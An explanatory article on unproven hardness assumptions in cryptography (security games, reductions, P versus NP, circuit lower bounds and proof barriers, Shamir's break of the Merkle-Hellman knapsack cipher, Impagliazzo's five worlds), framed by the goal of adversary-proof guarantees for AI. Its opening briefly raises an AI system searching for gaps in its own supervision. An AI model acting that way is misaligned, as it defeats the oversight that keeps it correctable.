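# Unproven hardness assumptions in cryptography and what they mean for adversary-proof guarantees about AI

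## What does cryptography guarantee, and against whom?

Cryptography is the study of how to keep information secret, or show that it is genuine, while an opponent tries to interfere. For centuries people trusted ciphers only because nobody seemed to have broken them. Since the 1970s cryptographers have defined mathematically what it would mean to break a scheme, and then tried to prove that no opponent with realistic resources can do it by any method. These proofs nearly always depend on a conjecture that some mathematical problem is too hard for any practical algorithm to solve.

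Some AI safety researchers would like this kind of guarantee for AI systems. Ordinary testing shows how a system behaves on the inputs the testers thought of, but a malicious user, or an AI system looking for gaps in its own supervision, may well find inputs that nobody tried.

Testing is a poor guide to security in cryptography too. Goldwasser (2002), in *Mathematical Foundations of Modern Cryptography*, points out that using a security system has no observable outcome except the guarantee that no one will crack it. An encrypted message looks the same whether or not somebody else is reading it. A large number of possible keys doesn't guarantee security either. A substitution cipher, which uses a secret table to replace each letter of the alphabet and the space with another symbol, has about 10^28 possible tables. A machine that tried 10^18 of them every second would need about 170 years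 on average to find the right one, yet a person can solve a long enough message by hand by counting how often each symbol occurs.

### Secrecy against an unlimited opponent

The strongest form of secrecy was also the first to have a full mathematical theory, set out in Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). It holds even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. One scheme that achieves it is the one-time pad, in which Alice and Bob share a key, a random string of bits as long as the message. Alice compares the message and key bit by bit, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. This operation is called exclusive-or and written ⊕. The message 0110 under the key 1010 becomes 1100. Bob applies the same key to 1100 and gets 0110 back.

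An eavesdropper who sees 1100 learns nothing about the message beyond its length. There are sixteen possible four-bit messages, and for each of them exactly one key would have produced 1100. Since all sixteen keys were equally likely, the ciphertext (the encrypted message) favours none of the messages over the others. In symbols, a scheme has perfect secrecy if, for every pair of messages m₀ and m₁ and every ciphertext c,

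Pr[Encrypt(k, m₀) = c] = Pr[Encrypt(k, m₁) = c],

where the probability is over the random choice of the key k. This is an unconditional guarantee: it holds whatever computer the eavesdropper owns, and it needs no conjecture.

The one-time pad needs a key as long as the message, and Shannon proved that no perfectly secret scheme can use a shorter one. Suppose there are fewer keys than possible messages. An eavesdropper can decrypt a ciphertext under every key, which gives at most one message per key. At least one possible message is therefore missing from the results, and the eavesdropper learns that it wasn't sent, so the scheme isn't perfectly secret. To send a one-gigabyte video with perfect secrecy, Alice and Bob must first exchange a one-gigabyte key by some safe route, and they can use it only once. If Alice encrypts two messages with the same pad, anyone who combines the two ciphertexts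 with ⊕ cancels the key and obtains the two messages combined with each other.

Much of what people now expect from cryptography is impossible against the computationally unlimited opponent Shannon assumed. Goldwasser lists digital signatures and public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate without having met to share a key, among the impossible tasks. Joint computation is one exception. Several parties can compute a result from their private data with unconditional security, provided that fewer than half of them misbehave and that every pair of honest parties has a perfectly private channel. For most other purposes, cryptographers have had to assume a weaker opponent.

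### Limiting the opponent

Modern security definitions cover only efficient adversaries, meaning those that finish in a reasonable time. The designer chooses a security parameter λ, which usually tracks the key length. An adversary is efficient if it is an algorithm whose running time stays below some polynomial in λ, such as λ³ or 50λ¹⁰, and it may use randomness. Trying all 2^λ keys takes a number of steps that exceeds any given polynomial once λ is large enough, so exhaustive search is not efficient.

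The definitions also allow the adversary a small chance of success, because a lucky guess is always possible. This chance must be negligible, meaning that as λ grows it eventually falls below 1/λ^c for every fixed c. For example, 2^−λ is negligible but 1/λ¹⁰⁰ is not. An adversary who repeats such an attack a polynomial number of times still has only a negligible chance of success.

Both notions are asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as λ grows without limit. As Goldwasser notes, a function can meet the definition of hardness and still be feasible to invert on 512-bit inputs. For keys of a fixed size, cryptographers instead state how many operations an attacker could perform without breaking the scheme, commonly 2^128. Someone guessing a 128-bit key has to try, on average, half of the 2^128 possible keys, or about 1.7 × 10^38. At 10^18 tries a second, this takes 1.7 × 10^20 seconds,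 or about 5 trillion years, several hundred times the age of the universe. A machine a thousand times faster would still need 5 billion years, and the designer can cancel its advantage by adding ten bits to the key.

That figure measures the work required by one method of attack, and the substitution cipher shows that such a figure may mean little by itself. Security definitions require a system to resist every efficient algorithm, including those nobody has thought of yet. They treat an opponent as an algorithm even though human codebreakers use judgment and intuition. *Formal Models for Cryptography* justifies this by arguing that modern systems are so complex that an attacker has to automate the attack anyway. An AI system is already a program, so the definitions cover it without further argument.

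### The security game

Having said who the adversary is, cryptographers still have to say what counts as a break. They do so with an imaginary contest, the security game, between the adversary and a referee whom they call the challenger. Wu, in *Cryptographic Definitions*, gives the standard version for encryption. It runs as follows:

1. The challenger draws a key k at random and keeps it secret.
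2. The adversary picks two messages of the same length, m₀ and m₁, and sends them to the challenger.
3. The challenger encrypts one of them and returns the ciphertext. In experiment 0 it encrypts m₀, and in experiment 1 it encrypts m₁.
4. The adversary outputs a bit, its guess at which experiment it is in.

The adversary's advantage is the gap between its behaviour in the two experiments:

Advantage = | Pr[output is 1 in experiment 0] − Pr[output is 1 in experiment 1] |.

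An adversary that ignores the ciphertext and guesses by tossing a coin has advantage 0, while one that can always read the message has advantage 1. The scheme is semantically secure if every efficient adversary has negligible advantage.

This definition is demanding. The adversary chooses the messages, so the guarantee holds even against an eavesdropper who already knows that the message is one of two, say "attack at dawn" and "attack at dusk". The adversary wins if it learns anything that distinguishes them, even one bit. But the challenger draws the key at random and independently of the adversary's program. The guarantee does not cover a key that the adversary has influenced or seen.

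The adversary's powers in the game matter as much as its running time. In the game above, the adversary sees a single ciphertext. Wu also defines a chosen-plaintext game, in which the adversary may submit many pairs of messages under the same key, and a chosen-ciphertext game, in which it may also ask for decryptions. A scheme can be secure in one game and easily broken in another. For example, any scheme that always encrypts the same message to the same ciphertext fails the chosen-plaintext game. The adversary submits the pair (m₀, m₀), then (m₀, m₁), and checks whether the second ciphertext matches the first. It wins every time without solving any hard problem.

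### What a reduction does

Cryptographers can't check every efficient algorithm to see whether it breaks a scheme, so they use a reduction, a proof that any efficient attack on the scheme can be turned into an efficient algorithm for some other problem. If that problem is hard, no efficient attack exists.

For example, a pseudorandom generator lets Alice and Bob replace the one-time pad's long key with a short one. The generator is an efficient procedure G that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer one. It is secure if no efficient algorithm can tell its output from truly random bits with more than negligible advantage. Alice and Bob share a 128-bit seed s, stretch it into a million-bit pad, and encrypt a message m as G(s) ⊕ m. They use each seed for only one message.

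Suppose an adversary A can tell such ciphertexts from noise. Then anyone can use A to test whether a string t is output of the generator G or pure noise. The tester gets a message m from A and gives back t ⊕ m. If t came from G, t ⊕ m is a genuine ciphertext. If t is noise, t ⊕ m is a message encrypted with a true one-time pad, so it is also noise. A's answer about t ⊕ m therefore serves as an answer about t, and it is right exactly as often as A is. The tester has thus broken the generator with hardly more computation than A uses.

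The argument also works for the two-message game, though the bound on the adversary's advantage doubles. The tester tosses a coin to choose m₀ or m₁, encrypts it with t, and declares t to be generator output if A guesses the coin correctly. When t is noise, A is right exactly half the time, by Shannon's result. When t is generator output and A has advantage ε, A is right with probability ½ + ε/2 (swapping its two answers if necessary), so the tester has advantage ε/2. If no algorithm within a given budget can test the generator with advantage above 2^−80, then no adversary with almost the same budget can break the encryption with advantage above 2^−79.

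The tester never needed to know how A works. It only gave A an input and read the output, which is why a half-page proof can cover attacks that nobody has invented. But the proof does not show that the generator is secure. Goldwasser describes such results as proofs of secure design, and as a double-edged sword: when a scheme is secure if and only if factoring large numbers is hard, either the scheme is secure or breaking it gives mathematicians a fast way to factor.

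### The problems underneath

An opponent with unlimited time could always defeat the generator. A 128-bit seed has only 2^128 possible values, so at most 2^128 of the 2^1,000,000 million-bit strings can appear as pads, and the opponent could list them all. The short key's security depends entirely on how long this would take. Security therefore requires a task that is easy for Alice and Bob but hard for everyone else.

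P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time on every input. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. For example, whether a number has a factor below some bound is in NP, because the factor itself is the proof. If P and NP were equal, finding a seed that produces a given pad would be about as easy as checking one, and no pseudorandom generator could exist. Most of modern cryptography therefore needs P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved.

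Cryptography needs more than P ≠ NP, which is about worst-case hardness. It says that for certain problems, every efficient algorithm fails on at least some inputs. But a user draws a key at random and can't search for the rare hard cases, so cryptography needs average-case hardness, where every efficient algorithm fails on almost all inputs from the distribution used. For example, the difficulty of finding a factor depends on how the number is chosen. A random large number is divisible by 2 half the time, but no published algorithm for ordinary computers can factor the product of two random primes of equal length, each hundreds of digits long, in practical time.

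The basic object with average-case hardness is the one-way function, which is easy to compute and hard to invert on a random input. Formally, f is one-way if an efficient algorithm computes it and every efficient adversary, given f(x) for a random x, has only a negligible probability of finding an x′ (not necessarily x itself) with f(x′) = f(x). *Open questions* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Kalai, 2024) explains that cryptographers need a problem that is hard on most inputs and for which they can efficiently produce an instance together with its solution. With a one-way function, they can pick a random x and compute f(x), which gives them the instance f(x) and its solution x. Most cryptographers, including Corrigan-Gibbs and Kalai, believe that one-way functions exist, but a proof would have to establish something stronger than P ≠ NP.

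One-way functions are also necessary for computational secrecy to go beyond Shannon's limit. Goldwasser reports a theorem that they exist if and only if it is possible to efficiently generate two sources of data that are statistically very different but that no efficient algorithm can tell apart. The million-bit pad and true noise would be such a pair.

### Three patterns of guarantee

The phrase "secure except with tiny probability" can mean quite different things, depending on what the speaker holds fixed and what is random. Three patterns recur in cryptography, the theory of algorithms and machine learning.

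| Pattern | Statement | Source of the randomness |
|---|---|---|
| For every adversary | For every efficient A, the advantage of A is negligible | The secret key, and the coins of the scheme and of A |
| For every input | For every input x, Pr[system errs on x] ≤ δ | The system's own coins |
| For typical inputs | Pr[system errs on x] ≤ δ | The input x, drawn from a distribution D |

Cryptography offers the for-every-adversary guarantee, which means that no efficient adversary can find a bad input, even if one exists. A hash function, for example, condenses a file of any size into a fingerprint of, say, 256 bits. There are more files than fingerprints, so some files must share a fingerprint. It may well be true, however, that no efficient adversary can produce two such files, and designers of signature schemes rely on this. The guarantee depends on a conjecture. It also covers only the goals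 and powers that the game gives the adversary. The one-time pad, for example, hides a message perfectly but does not prevent tampering. An attacker who flips one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the message that Bob reads, and Bob cannot detect the change.

Randomized algorithms often have guarantees that hold for every input. The Miller–Rabin test, the usual test for whether a large number is prime, uses a random number to look for evidence that the candidate is composite. For every composite candidate, a single round misses the evidence with probability at most 1/4, so forty independent rounds all miss it with probability below 10^−24. This bound requires no unproven assumption and holds even if an adversary chooses the candidate, as long as the random numbers are fresh and unpredictable. It fails if the adversary knows them in advance, because there are known methods for constructing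 composite numbers that pass the test for a fixed list of "random" choices. In practice, the random numbers usually come from a pseudorandom generator, so the guarantee again depends on a hardness assumption. This kind of guarantee also requires an exact definition of an error, which is straightforward for primality and much less so for the conduct of an AI system.

A test set in machine learning provides the typical-inputs guarantee. If a system handles 3 million independent random cases without a failure, a statistician can be 95% confident that its error rate on that distribution is below one in a million. The guarantee doesn't identify which inputs still cause errors, or cover inputs from a different distribution. Suppose the inputs are 40 bits long, all equally likely, and the error rate is exactly one in a million. Then about a million inputs cause a failure. A user with random inputs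 will rarely hit one, but an attacker needs only one and can find it in about a million random tries, or far fewer with some insight into the system.

### The conjecture and the implementation

The guarantee against every adversary is a theorem about abstract algorithms. In practice, it depends on two things that can fail separately. The first is the conjecture that the underlying problem is hard. If somebody found a fast way to distinguish the generator's output from random noise, Alice's encryption would lose its guarantee even if her software had no bugs.

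The other is the implementation, meaning the code and hardware that are supposed to carry out the scheme. Suppose Alice's programmer takes the 128-bit seed from the computer's clock, counted in seconds. An eavesdropper who knows the year in which she sent the message has only about 32 million seeds to try, roughly 2^25, and an ordinary laptop can try them all quickly. The generator may be as strong as assumed, and the reduction is still valid, but the reduction assumes a random seed and this one wasn't random. A device can also draw its seed properly and then leak it through side channels, such as the time or electrical power it uses, which the security game does not model.

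## Why has nobody proved that the underlying problems are hard?

An unconditional proof that Alice's generator is secure in the asymptotic sense would also prove P ≠ NP, which computer scientists have been trying to settle since 1971. The same is true of almost every scheme that goes beyond Shannon's limit, because these schemes need a one-way function, and if a one-way function exists, then P ≠ NP.

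### From encryption to P ≠ NP

Suppose someone could invert Alice's generator G, finding a seed for any pad that has one. To test whether a string t came from G, they would run the inverter on t, apply G to the seed it returned, and check whether the result was t. A match would almost certainly mean that t came from G, because a random million-bit string has a 128-bit seed with probability at most 2^−999,872. Anyone who could invert G could therefore break it, so a secure generator has to be a one-way function.

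Public-key schemes also need one-way functions. The software that creates a key pair turns random bits into a public key and a secret key. An attacker who could work back from the public key to random bits that produce it could rerun the software on those bits and get a working secret key. Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby proved in 1989 that several other tasks also require one-way functions, including identification and private-key encryption with keys shorter than the messages. Goldreich calls one-way functions necessary and sufficient for much of modern cryptography in *On the Use of Complexity in Cryptography*. The exceptions are unconditional schemes such as the one-time pad.

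One-way functions in turn require P ≠ NP. Inverting f means finding an x with f(x) = y, and anyone can easily check a proposed x by computing f(x). If P equalled NP, no function would be one-way, because an attacker could find x one bit at a time. They would first ask whether some x beginning with 0 satisfies f(x) = y. This question is in NP because such an x is itself a short proof of "yes", so a polynomial-time algorithm could answer it. If the answer is no, x begins with 1. The attacker would then fix the first bit and ask about the next, recovering a 128-bit input after 128 questions.

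A proof that P = NP might still leave ciphers secure in practice. An algorithm that takes n^100 steps is polynomial, but for n = 128 that is 2^700 steps, far more than it takes to try every 128-bit key. Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at the US standards agency NIST, told Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, that almost all cryptography would become breakable in theory, though not necessarily in practice.

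### How far the known proofs reach

Proving P ≠ NP requires ruling out every efficient algorithm for some NP problem. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity blog, 2026) gives the example of finding a large group of mutual friends in a social network. A proof would have to show that a neural network fails at this task whatever its weights, and that infinitely many other kinds of program also fail.

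Researchers usually measure progress with Boolean circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each computing a logical function of two bits, and its size is the number of gates. Each circuit handles inputs of one length, n. Any polynomial-time program can be converted into circuits of polynomial size, one for each n. To prove P ≠ NP, it would therefore be enough to show that some NP problem needs circuits of superpolynomial size, meaning that the number of gates eventually exceeds n^c for every fixed c.

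It is easy to prove that hard functions exist. There are 2^1024 different yes-or-no functions of ten bits. In a circuit with 50 gates, each gate applies one of 16 operations to two of at most 60 wires, so there are fewer than 2^791 such circuits. Fewer than one function in 2^230 therefore has a circuit that small. Shannon used this kind of counting in 1949 to show that almost every function of n bits needs about 2^n/n gates. But counting doesn't identify any particular hard function, let alone one in NP.

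The bounds for explicit functions are tiny by comparison. Norbert Blum proved a bound of about 3n gates in 1984, and it took 38 years to reach 3.1n. That was still the record when *Optimal Depth-Three Circuits for Inner Product* (2026) appeared in January. Later that year, Om Swostik Mishra and Rahul Santhanam reached 3.5n, a result cited in *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026).

The first bound to grow faster than any multiple of n came in November 2026, in an OpenAI paper on matrix multiplication. It concerns element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all the entries in a list are different. OpenAI didn't draw attention to the bound. Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT spotted it while reading the paper, according to *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026). *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4* (Go Check Yourself, 2026)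 then used the proof-checking software Lean to verify the step from OpenAI's result to ordinary circuits.

| Function | Circuit size |
|---|---|
| Explicit function, proved in 1984 | about 3n |
| Explicit function, proved in 2022 | about 3.1n |
| Element distinctness, proved in November 2026 | at least a constant times n(log n)^η, for some unknown η > 0 |
| Some NP problem, needed for this route to P ≠ NP | more than n^c for every fixed c |
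| Almost every function, by counting | about 2^n/n |

The new bound is far from anything a cryptographer could use. Element distinctness is an easy problem, because a circuit can solve it by sorting the list and comparing neighbours, using at most a constant times n(log n)² gates. The theorem also gives no value for η. In Go Check Yourself's version, a circuit for a list of 2^w numbers needs more than n(w^η − 3)/4 gates once w is large enough. If η were 0.1, that expression would be positive only for lists of more than 2^59,049 entries.

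The bound is smaller still for 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. 3-SAT is a standard NP-complete problem, so a fast algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (2026) gives a bound of about 2.43n gates, where n is the input length in bits. On an input of 1,000 bits, a bound of that size would rule out circuits of up to roughly 2,400 gates, whereas a designer who wants 128-bit security has to rule out attacks of up to 2^128 operations.

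Much stronger bounds exist for restricted kinds of computation. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP about circuits that can only add and multiply numbers. Such circuits can compute the determinant of an n × n matrix in polynomial size. The permanent has the same formula without the minus signs, but Anthropic showed that it needs circuits of size 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)), which grows faster than every polynomial because n^c is only 2^(c log n). Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that P ≠ NP doesn't follow because algebraic circuits may be much weaker than Boolean ones. For instance, a quick randomized test can tell whether an algebraic circuit of this kind computes anything other than zero, while the analogous question for Boolean circuits is NP-complete.

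### Three barriers

The bounds are weak partly because whole families of proof techniques can't work. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) lists three proven barriers: relativization, natural proofs and algebrization.

Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay found the relativization barrier in 1975. It affects diagonalization, the oldest way to prove that a problem is hard. The prover lists all the algorithms in some class and constructs a problem that each of them gets wrong on at least one input, usually by simulating the algorithm and reversing its answer. Such a proof treats algorithms as black boxes, so it normally remains valid if every algorithm can also use an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of some fixed kind in one step.

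Baker, Gill and Solovay constructed one oracle that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them different. The second can work by hiding marked strings. For each length n, the oracle marks either one string or none, and the problem is to decide which. A marked string proves that the answer is "yes", and checking it takes one question to the oracle. But when n is large, an algorithm that asks n^10 questions will almost always miss the marked string among 2^n possibilities. Gasarch (2026) points out in *AI, Math, the document-drop* that a technique that works with every oracle can't resolve P versus NP, because the answer depends on the oracle.

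Researchers turned to circuits partly to avoid this problem, since proofs about circuits can use the details of how the gates compute. In the 1980s they showed that circuits with a fixed number of layers need exponential size to compute parity, meaning whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. The proof works because randomly fixing most of the inputs of a small, shallow circuit usually makes its output constant, while parity still depends on every input left free.

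In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed that arguments of this type run into cryptography itself. They called a proof natural if it relies on a property of functions that meets three conditions:

- **Constructive:** given the full table of a function's 2^n outputs, an algorithm can check for the property in time polynomial in 2^n.
- **Large:** a random function has the property with probability at least 1/2^(cn), for some constant c.
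- **Useful:** no function with the property has polynomial-size circuits.

The parity proof fits this pattern, but for shallow circuits instead of general ones. It uses the property that a function stays non-constant whenever more than a few inputs are left free. With 20 inputs, there are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, ways to set each input to 0, set it to 1 or leave it free, so a computer can check them all against the function's table. Almost every random function has this property.

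A natural proof against general circuits would provide an attack on pseudorandom generators. Cryptographers can use a secure generator to build a family of pseudorandom functions. A secret key of λ bits selects a function f_k, which has a small circuit but whose outputs look random. With 20 input bits, the table of its outputs has 1,048,576 entries and resembles one of Alice's million-bit pads. Suppose somebody checks a table for a natural property. A random table has the property with probability at least 1/2^(cn), but the table of f_k never has it, because f_k has a small circuit. The check therefore distinguishes pseudorandom functions from random ones.

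The check takes time exponential in n, so it counts as a break only if the generator should have withstood that much computation. Suppose that attacks on the generator need time 2^(λ^ε), for some fixed ε > 0, to gain even a tiny advantage. If the designer sets λ = n^(2/ε), an attack should take at least 2^(n²) steps, but the check using the natural property takes only 2^(O(n)). The circuit for f_k is still polynomial in n, so the contradiction still holds. The best published attacks on factoring with ordinary computers correspond to an ε of about 1/3, for which λ = n^6 would be enough.

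If sufficiently strong pseudorandom generators exist, no natural proof can establish a superpolynomial circuit lower bound for any function. Anyone who trusts such generators must therefore expect a large class of attempted hardness proofs to fail. This assumption is stronger than the existence of a secure generator, and the barrier does not rule out proofs that use a property that few functions have or one that is infeasible to check. Diagonalization can use such a property by singling out one specially constructed function. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP end with a diagonalization, which should let them evade the natural proofs barrier, according to Aaronson (2026) in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

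By the early 1990s researchers had also found a way around relativization by replacing logic with arithmetic. "x and y" becomes xy, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. For inputs of 0 and 1 the formulas give the usual answers, but a prover can also evaluate them at other numbers and use the rules of polynomials. Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed in 2008 that this isn't enough either. Even combined with diagonalization, an argument can't settle P versus NP if it still holds when algorithms have access to an oracle and to a polynomial that extends the oracle beyond 0 and 1. They called this barrier algebrization.

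### P versus NP in December 2026

P versus NP remains open, and specialists disagree about how close a proof is. On 3 December, a day before *New Scientist* reported the superlinear circuit bound, Fortnow wrote that there are no good approaches and that no human or machine will find a proof in Fortnow's lifetime. Faisal reports that Zamir, who noticed the bound, told the magazine that the chance of a proof, previously put at 1 per cent, might now be 5 per cent.

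Aaronson is more hopeful. After OpenAI proved another lower bound that had seemed nearly as hard as P ≠ NP, Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that a proof of P ≠ NP now felt "not far". Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP is true has barely changed. It fell from 97 to 95 per cent when AI systems refuted a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and rose to 96 per cent after VP ≠ VNP was proved.

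### Failed searches as evidence

In the absence of a proof, people often argue that nobody has found a fast algorithm, so there is none. As a deduction this is invalid, but a failed search can still be evidence. How strong it is depends on how likely the search was to succeed if there was something to find. Let p be the probability, before the search, that a fast algorithm exists, and q the probability that the search would have found it if it did. After a failed search, the probability that one exists is

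p(1 − q) / (1 − pq).

If a fast algorithm for a problem has a 50 per cent chance of existing, a failed search for it lowers that probability by an amount that depends on how good the search was. A search with a 90 per cent chance of finding an existing algorithm lowers the probability to 9 per cent, while one with a 30 per cent chance lowers it only to 41 per cent. Nobody knows how likely the searches so far were to find a fast algorithm for factoring or 3-SAT if one exists.

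Past cases give mixed evidence about whether problems that seem hard really are. Gasarch recalls in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that people were sure nobody could trisect an angle with ruler and compass long before they had any idea how to prove it, and they were right. But the standard method for computing the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, had been the fastest known since the 1960s when OpenAI's model found faster ones in 2026. Experts can also be too confident that an algorithm exists. Aaronson often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident that matrix multiplication could approach n² steps, but OpenAI then proved that arithmetic circuits need about n^2.25.

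Predictions about conjectures have had mixed results too. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow warned that nobody could be completely confident in the strong Exponential Time Hypothesis or the Unique Games Conjecture, but thought researchers were unlikely to disprove them soon. Ten years later, AI systems refuted the strong Exponential Time Hypothesis and proved the Unique Games Conjecture.

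A faster Fourier transform is a modest improvement, and breaking a cipher usually takes a much larger one. Improvements that large do happen, as when Leonid Khachiyan found the first known polynomial-time algorithm for linear programming in 1979, more than thirty years after the subject began.

The evidence for P ≠ NP is also broader than the evidence for any one cryptographic assumption. There are tens of thousands of NP-complete problems, from scheduling to map colouring, and a fast algorithm for any of them would give fast algorithms for all of them, so every failed attempt to find one is evidence for P ≠ NP. Nobody has shown that factoring is NP-complete, and most researchers doubt that it is. A fast factoring algorithm could therefore exist even if P ≠ NP. The main evidence against one is that a smaller group of people has looked for it and failed. Even this evidence is uncertain, because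 an intelligence agency that found such an algorithm would have good reason to keep it secret.

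## Why must the problems be hard on average, and not only in the worst case?

The evidence for P ≠ NP is much broader than the evidence that factoring is hard, but building a cipher on an NP-complete problem doesn't by itself make it safer, because NP-completeness concerns only the hardest instances. Alice's key is random, so if attackers can break 99 keys out of 100, it hardly helps her that nobody can break the hundredth.

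Random instances of an NP-complete problem can be very easy. One such problem is to decide whether the nodes of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked nodes match. Suppose a network has 100 nodes, and a coin toss decides whether each pair is linked. On average it will contain about 61,000 groups of four nodes that are all linked to one another, and a single such group makes a three-colouring impossible. A computer can check all 3.9 million groups of four almost instantly, so it can nearly always show quickly that three colours are not enough.

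### A cipher built on an NP-complete problem

In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a public-key cipher based on the knapsack problem, which is NP-complete. The problem is to find which numbers in a list, called weights, add up to a given total. This is easy when each weight is larger than the sum of all the earlier ones, as in the list 3, 5, 11, 20, 41. A total of 57 must include 41, because the other four weights add up to only 39. That leaves 16, which is too small to include 20, so the remaining weights must be 11 and 5.

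Bob keeps this list secret and publishes a disguised version. He multiplies each weight by 47 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 83, which gives 58, 69, 19, 27, 18. (Merkle and Hellman also shuffled the list.) To send Bob the message 01101, Alice adds the second, third and fifth public weights and sends the total, 106. Bob multiplies 106 by 53, which undoes the multiplication by 47, and takes the remainder after dividing by 83. He gets 57 and uses his secret list to recover the message.

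An eavesdropper, Eve, sees only the public list and the number 106. With five weights she can try all 32 combinations, but Merkle and Hellman's design called for many more weights. According to Odlyzko's *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems*, about 100 seemed reasonable, because the best general algorithm would then need around 2^50 steps. At that size the cipher could run more than 100 times faster than RSA, the public-key system that relies on factoring being hard.

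In the spring of 1982, Adi Shamir announced an attack that exploits the disguise. Multiplying the public weight 58 by Bob's secret number 53 gives 3,074, which is 37 × 83 + 3, so the fraction 37/58 is almost equal to 53/83. The public weight 69 likewise gives 44/69, which is also close to 53/83. The fractions 37/58 and 44/69 therefore lie close together, differing by only 1/4,002. Eve doesn't know the numerators 37 and 44, but she knows that some choice of numerators must bring the fractions very close together.

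In an example this small, fractions can come that close by chance. In a full-size key, the weights are about 200 bits long, and the fractions for the five smallest secret weights agree so closely that there is usually only one possible set of numerators. Shamir noticed that an existing algorithm by Hendrik Lenstra could find them in polynomial time. Eve doesn't know which public weights hide the five smallest secret ones, but she can try every set of five, and a list of 100 weights has only about 75 million such sets.

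Eve can use any fraction close enough to 53/83, so she doesn't need Bob's own numbers. If she multiplies the public weights by 30 and takes remainders after dividing by 47, she gets 1, 2, 6, 11, 23. In this list too, each weight exceeds the sum of the earlier ones. The same operation turns 106 into 31, which is 23 + 6 + 2, so the message is 01101.

Shamir (1983), in *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Breaking the Basic Merkle-Hellman Cryptosystem*, reported that the method solves almost all equations of this kind. Lagarias, in *Performance Analysis of Shamir's Attack on the Basic Merkle-Hellman Knapsack Cryptosystem*, then proved that a version of it breaks at least a fraction 1 − c/n of keys with n weights, where c depends on how much longer the ciphertext is than the message. Keys with more weights were therefore less likely to survive the attack.

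The knapsack problem is NP-complete, but Merkle and Hellman's keys came from a small and unusually easy part of it, so even a proof of P ≠ NP would not have protected their users. The disguise was not the only weakness, since Odlyzko describes two further attacks that assume no hidden structure and solve many knapsacks with very large weights. Three years before the break, Shamir had called in *On the Cryptocomplexity of Knapsack Systems* for a complexity theory less concerned with the worst case.

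### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995), Impagliazzo described and named five possible answers to the question of how hard NP problems are.

| World | Hardness of NP problems | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something nearly equivalent | Only unconditional schemes such as the one-time pad |
| Heuristica | Some are hard in the worst case, but all are easy on average | As in Algorithmica, for practical purposes |
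| Pessiland | Some are hard on average, but there are no one-way functions | As in Algorithmica |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography is impossible | Pseudorandom generators, encryption with short shared keys, digital signatures |
| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography is possible | Everything in Minicrypt, and secret conversations between strangers |

Impagliazzo illustrates the worlds with a schoolteacher, Professor Grouse, who wants to humiliate the young Carl Friedrich Gauss by setting a problem that Gauss can't solve and then showing the class the answer. Grouse can't do this in Algorithmica, because Gauss can solve any problem whose answer Grouse can check. In Heuristica hard problems exist but are hard to find, so Grouse might need a week to find one that takes Gauss more than a day. A cipher with that property is useless, because attackers will usually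 put in far more effort than ordinary users.

In Pessiland, Grouse can easily set problems that Gauss can't solve, but Grouse can't solve them either. A program that produced hard problems together with their solutions would give a one-way function, as software that creates key pairs does, and Pessiland has no one-way functions. Hard problems there don't help Alice and Bob keep a message secret from Eve, because Bob can't solve them any more than she can.

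Grouse finally wins in Minicrypt, where he can use a one-way function to create hard problems whose answers he knows. In Cryptomania, he and a favourite pupil can even agree, in front of the whole class, on a problem that both of them can answer and Gauss cannot.

A proof of P ≠ NP would rule out Algorithmica under Impagliazzo's strictest definition, but not Heuristica or Pessiland. In Quanta Magazine's *Which Computational Universe Do We Live In?*, Yuval Ishai of the Technion says most cryptographers believe we live in Minicrypt or Cryptomania. Impagliazzo thought Cryptomania was closest to the real world but called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best". By his count in 1995, fast algorithms for both factoring and discrete logarithms would leave no public-key system secure.

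### Can NP-hardness provide a one-way function?

Cryptographers would like to prove that if P ≠ NP, one-way functions exist. Finding a function that is NP-hard to invert isn't enough. Bogdanov and Trevisan give a simple example of such a function in *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems*. The input is a 3-SAT formula φ and an assignment of true or false to each of its variables. The output is φ, preceded by 1 if the assignment satisfies φ and by 0 if it doesn't. To invert an output that begins with 1, an attacker has to find a satisfying assignment, which is NP-hard in general.

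This function is nevertheless easy to invert on random inputs. A random assignment satisfies a random condition on three variables with probability 7/8, so it satisfies 100 independent conditions only about once in 600,000 tries. The output therefore nearly always begins with 0, and the attacker then needs only an assignment that makes at least one condition false.

The usual way to prove a function f one-way from NP-hardness would be a reduction, an efficient procedure that solves every 3-SAT formula, including the hardest, using any device that inverts f on most random inputs. In 2003 Bogdanov and Trevisan showed that non-adaptive reductions of this kind, which fix all their queries to the device before receiving any answers, almost certainly don't exist.

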